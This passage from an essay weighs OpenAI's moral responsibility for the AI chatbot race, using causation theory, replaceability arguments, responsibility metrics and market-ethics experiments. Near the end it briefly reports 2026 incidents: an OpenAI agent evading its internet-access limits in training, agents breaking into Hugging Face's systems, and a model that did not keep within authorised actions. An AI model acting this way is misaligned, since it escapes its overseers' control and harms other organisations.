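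The answer also depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is "a chatbot race beginning in late 2022", the launch passes even the but-for test, since no other company was about to start one that December. If the outcome is "a chatbot race" at any time, the launch fails the test if a rival would eventually have started one, and a critic has to rely on the preemption argument or Touborg's.

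Simply choosing the narrower description would be too easy an answer for critics. Lewis warned against treating every detail of an event as essential to it. A heavy dinner can slow down a poison, so the victim dies later than they would have without the meal. If the exact moment is essential to the death, the dinner becomes one of its causes. Likewise, if the exact timing is essential to the race, everything that affected ChatGPT's release date becomes a cause of the race, including the distraction of GPT-4 that summer.

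Each side should therefore keep to one description of the outcome throughout. A critic who uses the date to prove causation has shown that OpenAI caused a race to begin in late 2022 instead of later. That critic can blame OpenAI for the harm of the earlier start, but not for all the harm the race has caused since. A defender who describes the outcome as a race at any time leaves out the months lost to the earlier start, and still has to answer for them.

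### Dividing responsibility among five firms

Causation is all or nothing, but responsibility seems to come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern extended Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation to measure degrees of responsibility. An act scores 0 if it did not cause the outcome and 1/(k + 1) if it did, where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the act. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch sides before any one remaining vote is decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those six votes scores 1.

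Suppose OpenAI and four rivals had all launched comparable chatbots on the same morning, and any one launch was enough to start a race. The other four launches would have to be removed before the race depended on OpenAI's, so k is 4 and each firm scores 1/5.

The ChatGPT launch is closer to Suzy's case, with one launcher and four backups. Chockler and Halpern work through only two throwers, but their model is simple to extend. Each rival gets one variable for whether it is ready and another for whether it launches first, and a ready rival can launch first only if OpenAI has not. None of the four rivals actually launched first. If we hold those four facts fixed and remove OpenAI's launch, there is no race. This alters none of the other facts, so k is 0 and OpenAI scores 1.

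Chockler and Halpern also give a stricter version. Holding it fixed that Billy's stone doesn't hit, while imagining that Suzy never threw, means supposing that Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses. That contradicts the assumption that his aim is perfect. If the model rules out such unreasonable combinations, one has to imagine that Billy did not throw at all. That is one change, and Suzy's score falls from 1 to 1/2. For the launch, the strict version rules out a rival that is ready, has a clear field and still does not launch. One then has to make all four rivals unready, which takes four changes, and OpenAI scores 1/5. (In their closing discussion Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's score as "0 or 1/2". This must be a slip, since 0 would mean that her throw was not a cause.)

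The choice between 1 and 1/5 therefore depends on whether it is reasonable to imagine a ready rival holding back. That is plainly reasonable for a company, as Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude shows, but not for a stone in flight. The rivals' record supports the higher score. A defender who wants the lower one has to show that the backups were as reliable as Billy's aim, so the defence still depends on the premise about rivals.

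The formula is also open to question. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions several alternatives. In one, the score is 1/2 to the power k, so it halves with each change needed. He also writes that there is not necessarily a right causal model. He regards this as an advantage because it turns an argument about causes into one about which model better represents the world.

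| Situation | Changes needed (k) | OpenAI's score, 1/(k + 1) | Score if it halves with each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches and no rival is ready | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Five firms launch together | 4 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| OpenAI launches and four rivals wait; a ready rival might hold back | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI launches and four rivals wait; a ready rival is sure to launch | 4 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

Another weakness is that the measure depends only on the smallest set of changes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, in which player 3 forms a responsible pair with either of the others. All three score 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. The paper instead uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the share of all possible joining orders in which a player's arrival is decisive. If those pairs and the full group are the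 only responsible groups, player 3 gets two-thirds and the others get one-sixth each. Similarly, in the strict version of the measure, Google and an entertainment start-up reduce OpenAI's score by the same amount, although Google was a much more plausible substitute.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of their rifles is loaded but not which. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose OpenAI thought it equally likely that none, one, two, three or four rivals were ready. On the strict version, its expected responsibility for a race would be the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, or about 0.46. If it also saw only a 10% chance that its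 launch would set off a race at all, the figure would drop to about 0.05. OpenAI's low expectation of a race would then reduce its degree of blame far more than the rivals did. But Chockler and Halpern note that a court may ask what an agent ought to have believed, and the same question applies to a company about to release a new kind of product worldwide.

They acknowledge that their measures leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which matter morally, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they call responsibility. They also cite a standard principle of American law that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy throw stones that hit a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. A score of 1/5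 would therefore not show that OpenAI deserves a fifth of the blame.

### Harm as a comparison

Someone can accept that OpenAI caused the race and still doubt that it did much harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, which is widely held, an event harms people to the extent that it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the owner of the bottle would have lost it anyway, Suzy's throw did him almost no harm. If Billy would have broken it a month later, her throw deprived the owner of a month's use. By the same reasoning, the harm done by the launch is the harm of the actual race minus the harm of the race that would have started later.

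This account fits the most careful version of the replaceability defence, and it explains why estimates of the delay matter even though the question of causation doesn't depend on them. Anyone deciding what to do needs the same comparison, so a company considering a launch should want to know how much worse the world will be if it goes ahead.

The best-known objection comes from preemption itself. If harm is measured against what would have happened otherwise, Suzy did almost no harm, because Billy would have broken the bottle, and Billy did none, because his stone hit nothing. Yet the owner has lost $100. Derek Parfit discussed this kind of case in 1984, with poisoners and gunmen in place of stone-throwers. He kept the comparison but applied it to groups. Even if neither person individually harms the victim, the two together do, since the victim would have been better off if both had acted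 differently. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Parfit's solution works well for firms that launch together, but less well for ChatGPT, because most of the supposed group had not yet acted. It is odd to say that OpenAI and Google together harmed the public in November 2022 when Google was holding back. A critic could reply that the companies that launched later also belong to the group, but most of those launches were responses to the first one.

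Another objection is that the account makes the harm of an act depend on whether someone else was ready to do the same thing. On this account, a gunman's shot counts as nearly harmless if a second gunman is waiting around the corner. The first gunman could even reduce the harm of his own shot by hiring the second in advance. A technology company could do the equivalent by helping its competitors get ready, or merely by convincing everyone that they were ready. By this measure, each company would do less harm as more companies joined the race, even though the race as a whole might become far more dangerous.

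Defenders of the account usually answer that harm is only one part of ethics. Suzy can wrong the owner, and owe him an apology and a new bottle, without leaving him much worse off. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the replaceability defence considerably, because a substitute would then reduce the harm OpenAI did but leave open whether OpenAI acted wrongly.

### When the alternative is seconds away

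In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Company* (1932), a New Hampshire court had to put a value on a preempted loss. A fourteen-year-old boy sitting high on a bridge where boys often played lost his balance, grabbed at an electric wire, and died from the shock. The company had left its wires uninsulated, but it could argue that the boy was already falling and would have been killed or badly hurt even without the current.

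The court allowed the claim to go to a jury and treated the fall as a question about what the boy had lost. If he would have fallen to his death, the company would owe nothing for the loss of his life, because the current had taken only a few seconds of it, and at most something for any pain he had felt from the shock. If he would have survived with serious injuries, it would owe the value of the life and earnings he could have expected in that condition. Even where the company would owe almost nothing, the court did not suggest that something other than the current had killed him.

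The ruling applies the comparative account and leaves causation intact. It also shows how strong the alternative has to be to remove nearly all of the damages. The boy had already lost his balance and was certain to fall, whereas a rival's chatbot launch was months away, and the rival might have decided against it. By the court's method, OpenAI would be responsible for the months in between and for the chance that no rival would have launched.

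The threat in *Dillon* was also an accident, and courts have sometimes been stricter when the other cause is a wrongdoer. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1970), a careless driver injured a man's leg, and before the case came to trial a robber shot the man in the same leg, which doctors then amputated. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the driver liable for the continuing disability as though the shooting had not happened. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1982), an unrelated disease later disabled an injured worker, and the same court made the employer pay only for the years before that. The contrast is not a settled principle, because the judges in *Jobling* criticised the reasoning in *Baker*, and in both cases the second cause actually occurred. Still, it is obviously unfair to let each of two wrongdoers reduce what he owes by pointing to the other.

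In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, the philosopher Carolina Sartorio (2004) imagines a leak at a chemical plant. Two workers in separate rooms must each press a button at the same moment to prevent an explosion, but both decide to keep reading their magazines. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, but Sartorio thinks both are responsible for it, because otherwise each worker's failure would excuse the other's. If one button had jammed, she would consider the worker at the other lucky, and responsible only for failing to try.

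She also argues that neither worker's failure caused the explosion. She reasons that a failure to press is not a cause when the other button is jammed, and that one worker's causal powers are the same whether the other button is jammed or neglected. Halpern and Pearl's definition seems to give a different result, since it would treat the two failures like the arsonists' two matches and count both as causes. But the workers are responsible on either view, so a defender who proved that OpenAI did not cause the race would still have to prove that it was not responsible for it.

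Avoiding a race was a little like preventing the explosion, because every company that could start a race had to hold back. If several had been about to launch, each would have been like a worker with a magazine, and none could have used the others as an excuse. Only something impersonal, such as the accidental leak of a very good model, would have resembled the jammed button. As far as anyone can tell, though, Anthropic and Google were still holding back in November 2022. OpenAI's position is therefore worse than either worker's, since its own restraint might have been enough to prevent a race for a while.

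### How people judge replaceable contributors

Ordinary judgements of responsibility seem to take replacements into account. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) reports three experiments with 100 people each, two on an online research platform and one with Stanford undergraduates. In each experiment, half the participants read about villages that build ships. A ship needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor, and if one is unavailable, the village can ask another person with the same trade. The other half read about machines made of three types of gear, with spares. The ship or machine was always a success, and participants rated each contributor's responsibility for that success from 0 to 100.

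The first experiment varied the number of possible replacements from none to three. Ratings fell as the number rose, and the first replacement made the largest difference. Wu and Gerstenberg explained the pattern by the probability that at least one replacement would have been available. If each of n replacements is independently available with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of several independent rivals would launch. Their fitted model predicts a rating of about 88 for a craftsperson with no possible replacement and about 60 for one with a certain replacement. For gears, the figures are about 86 and 44.

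The second experiment also varied how busy the replacement craftspeople were and how brittle the spare gears were. A craftsperson with four replacements who were probably free received an average rating of 63, while one whose four replacements were probably busy received about 70. Participants therefore considered the replacements' availability as well as their number. The third experiment varied how available the actual contributor had been, to test the theory that a replacement matters more when one was likely to be needed. That theory predicted the ratings poorly. Replaceability again lowered them, and participants assigned more responsibility to gears that had been likely to work.

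OpenAI's defenders are right that people hold someone less responsible when others could have stepped in, but the reduction is modest. Even when a replacement is certain to be available, the fitted responsibility rating for a craftsperson falls by only about a third. A defence on which OpenAI deserves "little or no blame" would need a much larger reduction. A substantial minority of participants ignored replacements altogether. In the first experiment, a model in which only the actual contribution matters best described 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople. One participant explained that the ship needed all three trades, so all three people shared equally in the success.

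The experiments also differ from the launch in that each replacement would have done the same job with no delay, and the fitted model treated the replacements' availability as independent. They therefore don't capture the lost months or firms that waited for one another. People judged gears much as they judged craftspeople, which suggests that the ratings mostly reflect causal role rather than moral blame. The outcomes were also successes, and the findings may not extend to harm. It makes sense to give a village's only tailor extra credit, because the village depends on her more. It is less clear that a vandal deserves less blame because many others would have done the same damage.

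Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to follow the same pattern as credit, and cite a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which more participants were willing to let a mouse die for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. In a market, a trader can think that somebody else will make the deal anyway. The result shows how readily people act on the replaceability defence when they stand to gain, but neither it nor the ratings of carpenters and gears can show that the defence is a good one.

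## Whether near-inevitability reduces blame

A company can cause a harm and still have a good excuse. Suppose Google would have launched a comparable chatbot in the summer of 2023. OpenAI would still have caused the race that began in 2022, but a defender could say that OpenAI did little wrong, or deserves little blame, because a similar race would soon have started anyway.

### Judging an act by the difference it makes

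The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that someone else would take the job if he refused. His argument has some force if acts are right or wrong because of their consequences. If the same weapons would appear on the same day without him, refusing would only spare him personal involvement.

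Real cases are rarely so simple, since one person's refusal can encourage others to refuse. Glover also distinguished "someone else would do it" from "my share is too small to matter". He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each plainly harms one villager. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit did, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover thought that each bandit does as much harm the second way as the first. A defender of OpenAI therefore can't add that the launch harmed each person only slightly, because a small loss of time to prepare for advanced AI may be a large harm when spread over eight billion people.

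MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applied similar reasoning to jobs. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If the person who would otherwise get the job would save nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking it. The same reasoning applies to harm. Sophie might instead become an engineer at a petrochemical company and give most of her salary away. Someone else would otherwise have done the engineering, so she makes nobody worse off unless she causes more emissions than that person would have. Her donations, meanwhile, make some people better off. MacAskill argues that if the people most exposed to climate change understood all this, they would ask her to take the job.

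MacAskill's argument is the best philosophical support for the defence, but he ranks careers by how much good they do and leaves aside what people are obliged to do and how much blame they deserve. He also refuses to extend the argument to "reprehensible" work such as contract killing, partly because there are strong reasons against such work besides its consequences.

The replaceability argument is also unusually strong for jobs, because the vacancy already exists and an employer is looking for someone to fill it. There was no such vacancy for a company to launch the first mass-market chatbot. At the illustrative rates used earlier, rivals would have filled between 30% and 60% of the gap if OpenAI had released no chatbot for a year. Someone who judges acts by the difference they make should subtract that share from the harm and hold OpenAI responsible for the rest.

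### When the substitute would have been worse

A stronger version of the argument is that the substitute would have done more harm. The philosopher Scott Wisor calls this the moral problem of worse actors. He describes a reasonably decent agent who is considering something she normally ought not to do. If she refuses, a worse agent will do it, with much worse results. She can easily and reliably foresee this, and only one of them can do it at a time.

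Wisor's real example is Talisman, a Canadian company that had a stake in Sudanese oil. The revenue helped the government fight a war that did great harm to civilians. Talisman sold its stake under pressure from campaigners. The buyer, an Indian company, was less open to such pressure and less likely to follow good labour and environmental practices.

Wisor argues that taking a worse agent's place becomes easier to justify as the gap between the two agents grows, and may even become a duty. Wisor still considers it objectionable, and thinks the agent takes on further duties by doing it. This position rejects the view that the consequences of refusing are irrelevant, which is hard to maintain if refusing a job at a weapons laboratory would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. It also rejects the view that only outcomes count, which would give an officer a duty to lead a massacre of a thousand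 villagers whenever his deputy would otherwise kill the same thousand and also break one person's finger.

To argue that a worse company would otherwise have launched a chatbot, OpenAI would first have to name that company. Google was the most plausible independent substitute, and it was more cautious than OpenAI. Meta is a better candidate, since it released Galactica to the public with little apparent preparation, but it probably didn't have a good enough model.

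OpenAI would also have to show that its launch kept the worse company out. An oil company that keeps its stake in a field prevents another company from buying it, but launching ChatGPT didn't prevent Google or Meta from releasing chatbots, and both did so sooner than they otherwise would have. A defender might reply that OpenAI set a standard that later companies had to match, by training its chatbot on human feedback and making it refuse some requests. This may be partly true, but Google had filtered LaMDA, and DeepMind had trained Sparrow on human feedback, before ChatGPT appeared.

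Wisor accepts that an agent may act on an uncertain prediction, provided she gives it less weight. He suggests that even a 40% chance of a worse agent stepping in could matter if the results would be bad enough. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's launch does one unit of harm and the worse company's would do three. If OpenAI holds back, the expected harm is 40% of three, or 1.2 units, so launching looks slightly better. But that assumes launching is certain to keep the other company out. If it has only a 50% chance of doing so, the expected harm from launching is one unit plus half of 1.2, or 1.6 units, and holding back is better. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether launching would keep the other company out.

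Wisor thinks an agent in this position should also say openly that the act is regrettable, work for rules that would stop anyone from doing it, and help compensate those it harms. OpenAI expressed no regret at the launch, which it presented as a useful step. Its record on such rules is mixed. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but a month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act.

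### A person who could not have avoided it

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his best-known example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, and will force him to if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he seems just as responsible for it as he would have been if Black had not been there.

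OpenAI was freer than Jones, because it could have held ChatGPT back, even if it could not have prevented a race. If Jones is to blame for an act he couldn't avoid, it is hard to see why the presence of rivals would excuse a company that had a choice.

The defender's best reply comes from Peter van Inwagen, who argued in 1978 that Frankfurt's examples don't settle who is responsible for general facts. On his view, a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if he could have prevented it. OpenAI might then be responsible for the particular race that began in late 2022 but not for the fact that some chatbot race took place. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza disagree. They imagine an assassin who shoots a mayor for his own reasons, unaware that an accomplice has put a device in his brain that would have made him shoot if he had wavered. They think the assassin is responsible for the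 fact that somebody shot the mayor, although he could not have prevented it. Even if van Inwagen is right, his argument helps OpenAI only with the general fact, and the months lost to an earlier start are part of the particular race.

Frankfurt replaced the principle he rejected with a narrower one, that a person is not responsible for something he did *only because* he could not have done otherwise. This could excuse a company that would happily have waited and launches only because it is convinced that a race is about to begin whatever it does. It would not excuse a company that wants to launch for its own reasons when a rival happens to be ready too, even though the two look the same from outside. OpenAI's stated reasons were to learn from real use, to show the public what was coming and to prepare its systems for GPT-4, and all of them would have applied if it had had no rivals. On that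 evidence, Google's readiness played almost no part in OpenAI's decision, just as Black played no part in Jones's.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams's 1973 example resembles Glover's, but he drew a different lesson from it. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and a family to support. He is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will pursue the research with much greater zeal. Judged by consequences alone, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. He argued that a person who must drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans make that useful has lost his integrity.

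MacAskill replies that many people have no deep commitment against the work in question, so doing it does not violate their integrity. He adds that other people's commitments rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the thought of working for an oil company because such work usually makes climate change worse, but if taking the job would reduce the damage, her deeper commitment favours taking it. MacAskill points to Friedrich Engels, who supported Karl Marx by working for a capitalist firm he detested. Engels seems to have shown more integrity by staying than he would have by resigning.

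Wisor adds a test of George's sincerity. George may still be a person of integrity if he takes the job reluctantly and works slowly, but his claim to be preventing something worse is no longer believable if he collects promotions and bonuses and then moves to an even worse laboratory.

It is not obvious which commitment OpenAI would have broken. In its 2018 charter, the company worried that the late stages of AGI development might become a race that left too little time for safety precautions, and it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A critic can say that a company with those worries should have been the last to set off a race. A defender can answer that GPT-3.5 was a long way from AGI, and that OpenAI was also sincerely committed to releasing early systems to learn from them. The defender's case is stronger,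 because Williams's argument protects the commitments an agent really has, and OpenAI's leaders seem to have believed in early release. The argument would have applied much more strongly to Anthropic if it had launched Claude in 2022, given its reasons for waiting.

### If every company can say it

Any company could use this defence. If Google had launched first, it could have said that OpenAI would have done so anyway, and Meta could have said the same about both. If the defence works for each company, a group of companies can together produce something terrible without any of them being to blame.

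Opponents of abolishing the British slave trade used the replaceability defence in the 1790s, saying that other nations would take over whatever trade Britain gave up. William Pitt, the prime minister, disputed this, arguing that France was busy with a rebellion in its Caribbean colony and that other countries lacked the capital. He also asked how such an evil could ever end if each nation waited "till the concurrence of all the world shall have been obtained". Pitt's opponents were partly right, since other nations went on trading for decades after Britain stopped in 1807, but few people now think that this would have excused Britain for continuing.

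A defender can reply that an excuse can be true even if many people can use it. If each of five companies is replaceable, each makes little difference by holding back. On this view, the failure belongs to the group, or to a government that should have made rules for all of them, and blaming one company is unfair. It may also be useless if it leaves the other four free to carry on.

The replaceability defence is a good reply when the substitutes would act regardless of what anyone else does. It is much weaker when each company is replaceable only because the others reason in the same way. Five companies might all prefer to wait, but each believes the others are about to launch and concludes that waiting is pointless. All five launch, and each can truthfully say that the race would have happened without it. But their shared belief made the race inevitable, so each company is excusing its launch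 by pointing to launches made for the same reason.

Each company in that example is still less to blame than one that starts a race alone, because it faces a real coordination problem and its restraint alone would achieve little. But OpenAI was not quite in that position, because the others had not launched. Its defence would rely on what they might have done for the same bad reason.

### What the company believed

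People have to make decisions based on what they believe at the time. Evidence about Google that came to light in 2025 can help show how much harm the launch did, but it can't have been among OpenAI's reasons in 2022. A burglar who learns at his trial that the house was going to burn down that night is still a burglar, even though he did the owner very little harm.

Sincere belief is also not enough to reduce blame. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford held the owner guilty of the deaths even though the owner sincerely thought the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe that on the evidence he had. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

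So the replaceability defence should get three different verdicts, depending on what OpenAI's leaders thought:

- **They had good reason to believe that a rival was about to launch.** Perhaps they had a reliable report of a date. If they launched for that reason, they have a fair excuse, even if the rival later cancelled. They could reasonably have thought that waiting would achieve almost nothing.
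- **They believed it on poor evidence.** Perhaps they relied on rumours because a rival's launch would have been convenient to believe in. Then they resemble the shipowner. The belief explains the decision, but they are to blame for not checking it, and more so if checking would have been easy.
- **They didn't think about it.** Then they have no excuse of this kind. If a rival was in fact about to launch, they were lucky that their decision made less difference than it might have.

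The press reports that OpenAI hurried to avoid being upstaged point to one of the first two. In November 2022, public evidence showed that several companies could build chatbots, but not that any of them was about to release a general assistant. Unless OpenAI had better private information, a belief that a comparable launch was weeks away would have been a guess, though not a foolish one.

Even a justified belief that a rival would launch anyway excuses a launch only if the company has certain motives. Wisor distinguishes between doing something to keep a worse agent from doing it and doing it merely because a worse agent is there. A company that hurries because it thinks a rival is close and wants to win the customers itself has a reason to launch, but it is not trying to improve the outcome. Wanting to avoid being upstaged sounds more like this second motive.

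The leaders' own recollections best fit a different excuse, that they did not expect the launch to set off a race. This may be a good excuse, but it would apply equally to a company with no rivals. It also raises Clifford's question of whether they had done enough to justify their belief, particularly since colleagues had objected that the product was not ready.

### Credit and blame

Replaceability reduces OpenAI's credit for alerting the public as well as its blame for the race. A simple test of the defence is therefore whether the person making it applies it to both the credit and the blame.

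The discounts for harm and benefit don't have to be equal. If Sophie had not become an engineer, her replacement would have caused the same emissions but would not have given the salary away. She can fairly say that only the harm would have happened without her. OpenAI could make a similar claim if it named a benefit that a substitute would not have provided. One candidate is free access to ChatGPT, though that was also what alarmed Google so much. Another is OpenAI's published safety research, but DeepMind and Anthropic published safety research too.

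Critics must also apply the replaceability argument consistently. If they say OpenAI deserves no thanks for the early warning because GPT-4 or Google would soon have provided one, they concede that much of the harm would have happened anyway.

A company that says replaceability reduces its blame might still claim the credit by saying that credit goes to whoever did a good thing, even if others were ready to do it. People usually do give credit this way, as when patients thank the surgeon who operated on them although another surgeon was on duty. But if being replaceable doesn't cancel the surgeon's credit, it shouldn't cancel the blame of a surgeon who operated drunk on a night when the other one was drunk too. OpenAI can choose a rule that gives it most of the credit and most of the blame, or one that gives it a reduced share of both.

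### How people use the excuse

Economists have tested how readily people who stand to gain use the excuse that someone else would have acted anyway. Bartling and Özdemir's *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023) reports experiments in which people could act selfishly, sometimes with another person ready to do so if they declined. Schulz's *Morals & Markets* (2018), an undergraduate seminar paper, describes the design of an earlier version. In one game, a player could keep some money or give it up, which sent three times as much to charity. In the replacement version, two other players could take the money if the first did not. First players took it about as often in both versions, and participants agreed that taking it was inappropriate.

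A second set of games, in which players could take money from another participant, gave much the same result. In a third set, one player made an unfair offer, and up to three others could accept it in turn. If they all refused, nobody got anything. Unlike in the first two sets, people accepted more often when more players could accept after them, and there was no consensus that accepting was wrong.

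The working paper, Bartling and Özdemir (2017), concluded that people did not use the replaceability excuse where a social norm condemned the selfish act, and were more inclined to use it where no norm existed. The published abstract is more cautious, calling the data "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024) found a setting in which a norm hardly helped. Five buyers and five sellers traded an imaginary good. Every trade earned the two traders money but cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The first trades were very profitable, but by the end a buyer and a seller had only €0.20 to share. In one version each person could trade once, and in another up to three times. The third had no personal limit, so anybody could make a trade that somebody else had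 refused.

| Version | Trades completed, as a share of what purely selfish traders would make | Participants who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| One trade each | 75.5% | 16% |
| Up to three trades each | 78.3% | 32% |
| No personal limit | 99% | 83% |

Only 9% of the people in the last row would cancel a donation for €0.20 when deciding alone. Participants in all three versions rated cancelling a donation for €1 as, on average, somewhat inappropriate at best, so they knew the norm but ignored it.

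Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a few callous people did most of the trading once nothing limited them. They formed groups of people who all cared moderately about the donations, and these groups still completed 99.8% of the trades. To change what people believed about one another, the researchers then told some groups about an earlier session in which many traders were still active at a late stage, and others about a session in which nobody was. Among those who had to move first at that stage, 70% of those told about the active traders tried to trade, compared with 44% of the others. So believing that others would trade in their place made people more likely to trade. One weakness is that a second measure, based on traders' estimates of how likely their own choice was to matter, did not agree with the measure of belief that the researchers relied on.

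Spectators with nothing to gain made similar predictions about how many people would trade, so the traders were not deceiving themselves. They expected others to step in, and they were right, partly because the others expected the same of them, as in the five-company example. Afterwards, participants in the markets with several trades each thought their peers cared less about the donations than they did. Companies in a race could easily make the same mistake about each other's concern for safety.

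These results help interpret the mouse experiment that Wu and Gerstenberg cited. Other economists later found that the difference between markets and individual decisions disappeared when people deciding alone also made the decision repeatedly. Ziegler and colleagues accounted for repetition and still found a difference when each person could trade only once. Over four rounds, 89% of traders cancelled at least one donation for €1.50 or less, compared with 59% of those deciding alone. But donations collapsed only when traders could completely replace one another.

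It is unclear why a norm restrained people in one study and failed in the other. Danzer and Holzmann (2025) investigated this in *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft, by surveying 2,414 people in Germany. Participants chose between products such as a cheap flight and a more expensive but cleaner train journey, and the researchers paid out some of the choices in money or carbon reductions. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. Such statements led to more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing. They also made people think selfish choices were more common, and changed how acceptable those choices seemed. If that result holds up, repeating the excuse can weaken the norm that would otherwise limit it.

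People who disapprove of an act will do it for ten cents once they think someone else would. That is a reason to be suspicious of the excuse, but it doesn't show whether the excuse is good.

### Was there a norm against release?

If a clear norm limits the excuse, it matters whether AI companies had one in 2022. The experimenters measured norms by paying participants to guess how most others would judge an act. Nobody seems to have measured norms this way among AI company staff before ChatGPT, so the evidence is indirect.

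OpenAI had once tried to establish such a norm. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse it. Many researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger, and it released the full model that November. By 2022 the field was moving towards openness. Meta and an international group of researchers had each published large language models, and in August Stability AI released an image generator that anybody could download. In June of that year, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had published joint recommendations for deploying language models responsibly, on the assumption that companies would release them.

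Researchers disagreed about whether it was unethical to build systems that are easy to misuse. When Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people working on language technology in mid-2022, a little under 60% agreed that it was, which is far from the consensus in the donation game.

Google's and Anthropic's restraint doesn't establish a norm either. Google spoke mostly about its own products and reputation. Anthropic had not publicised Claude, so few outsiders could have known it was holding anything back or felt bound to do the same. There was a weaker norm against careless release, as Meta discovered when scientists attacked Galactica. OpenAI could argue that it respected that norm by testing ChatGPT and listing its faults.

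OpenAI therefore probably broke no shared rule by launching. This counts modestly in its favour, since people deserve more blame for breaking a rule that everybody around them accepts. It also means that a company tempted to reason that "someone else will" in November 2022 lacked one of the few known checks on that excuse, a clear shared norm.

### The same reasoning in 2026

By 2026, companies were putting this reasoning into their policies. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle the risks of its models. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

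This is better than an excuse made afterwards in one respect. Anthropic said in advance what would change its behaviour, so outsiders can ask whether its belief about its rivals is justified. The condition also has a serious argument behind it, which returns to the problem of worse actors. If equally capable and less careful companies carry on, a pause may only put them ahead.

But every company can use the excuse that it need pause only when it is clearly ahead. If several are level and all use it, none of them pauses. By that standard, Anthropic could have released Claude in 2022, when it had no significant lead over OpenAI but held Claude back anyway.

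That September, one of OpenAI's AI agents got around the restrictions on its internet access during a training run. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Competitors kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

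OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, and a US senator had opened an investigation. Even so, the episode shows that a leading company can hold back a finished model while its rivals keep releasing theirs. Competition makes holding back expensive, but the company still makes the decision.

The September case also differs from the 2022 launch in the kind of harm. When an OpenAI agent breaks into somebody's computers, the damage adds to whatever other companies' agents do. Google's next model would not have done that particular damage instead. Wisor leaves such cases out of his problem for this reason, giving the example of arms sales to a war zone where every extra shipment means more deaths. The replaceability defence has almost no force against harms that add up in this way, so it has to be about the race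 between companies. Some complaints about ChatGPT concern harms that add up, such as the false answers it gave its users before any rival had a comparable product.

Restraint can also spread from one company to another. Earlier that September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for anyone else to agree. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Promising is easier than pausing, and it is too early to know how much this promise will achieve. But it is consistent with the trading experiment, in which people who heard that others had stopped were less likely to trade.

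## Whether being first carries its own responsibility

If chatbots were ever going to reach the public, some company had to go first. A defender of OpenAI can argue that going first is only a matter of order, so the first company should answer for no more than those that follow a few months later. Critics reply that a first launch has effects a second cannot have, and they give several arguments for this, some much stronger than others.

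### Ending other companies' restraint

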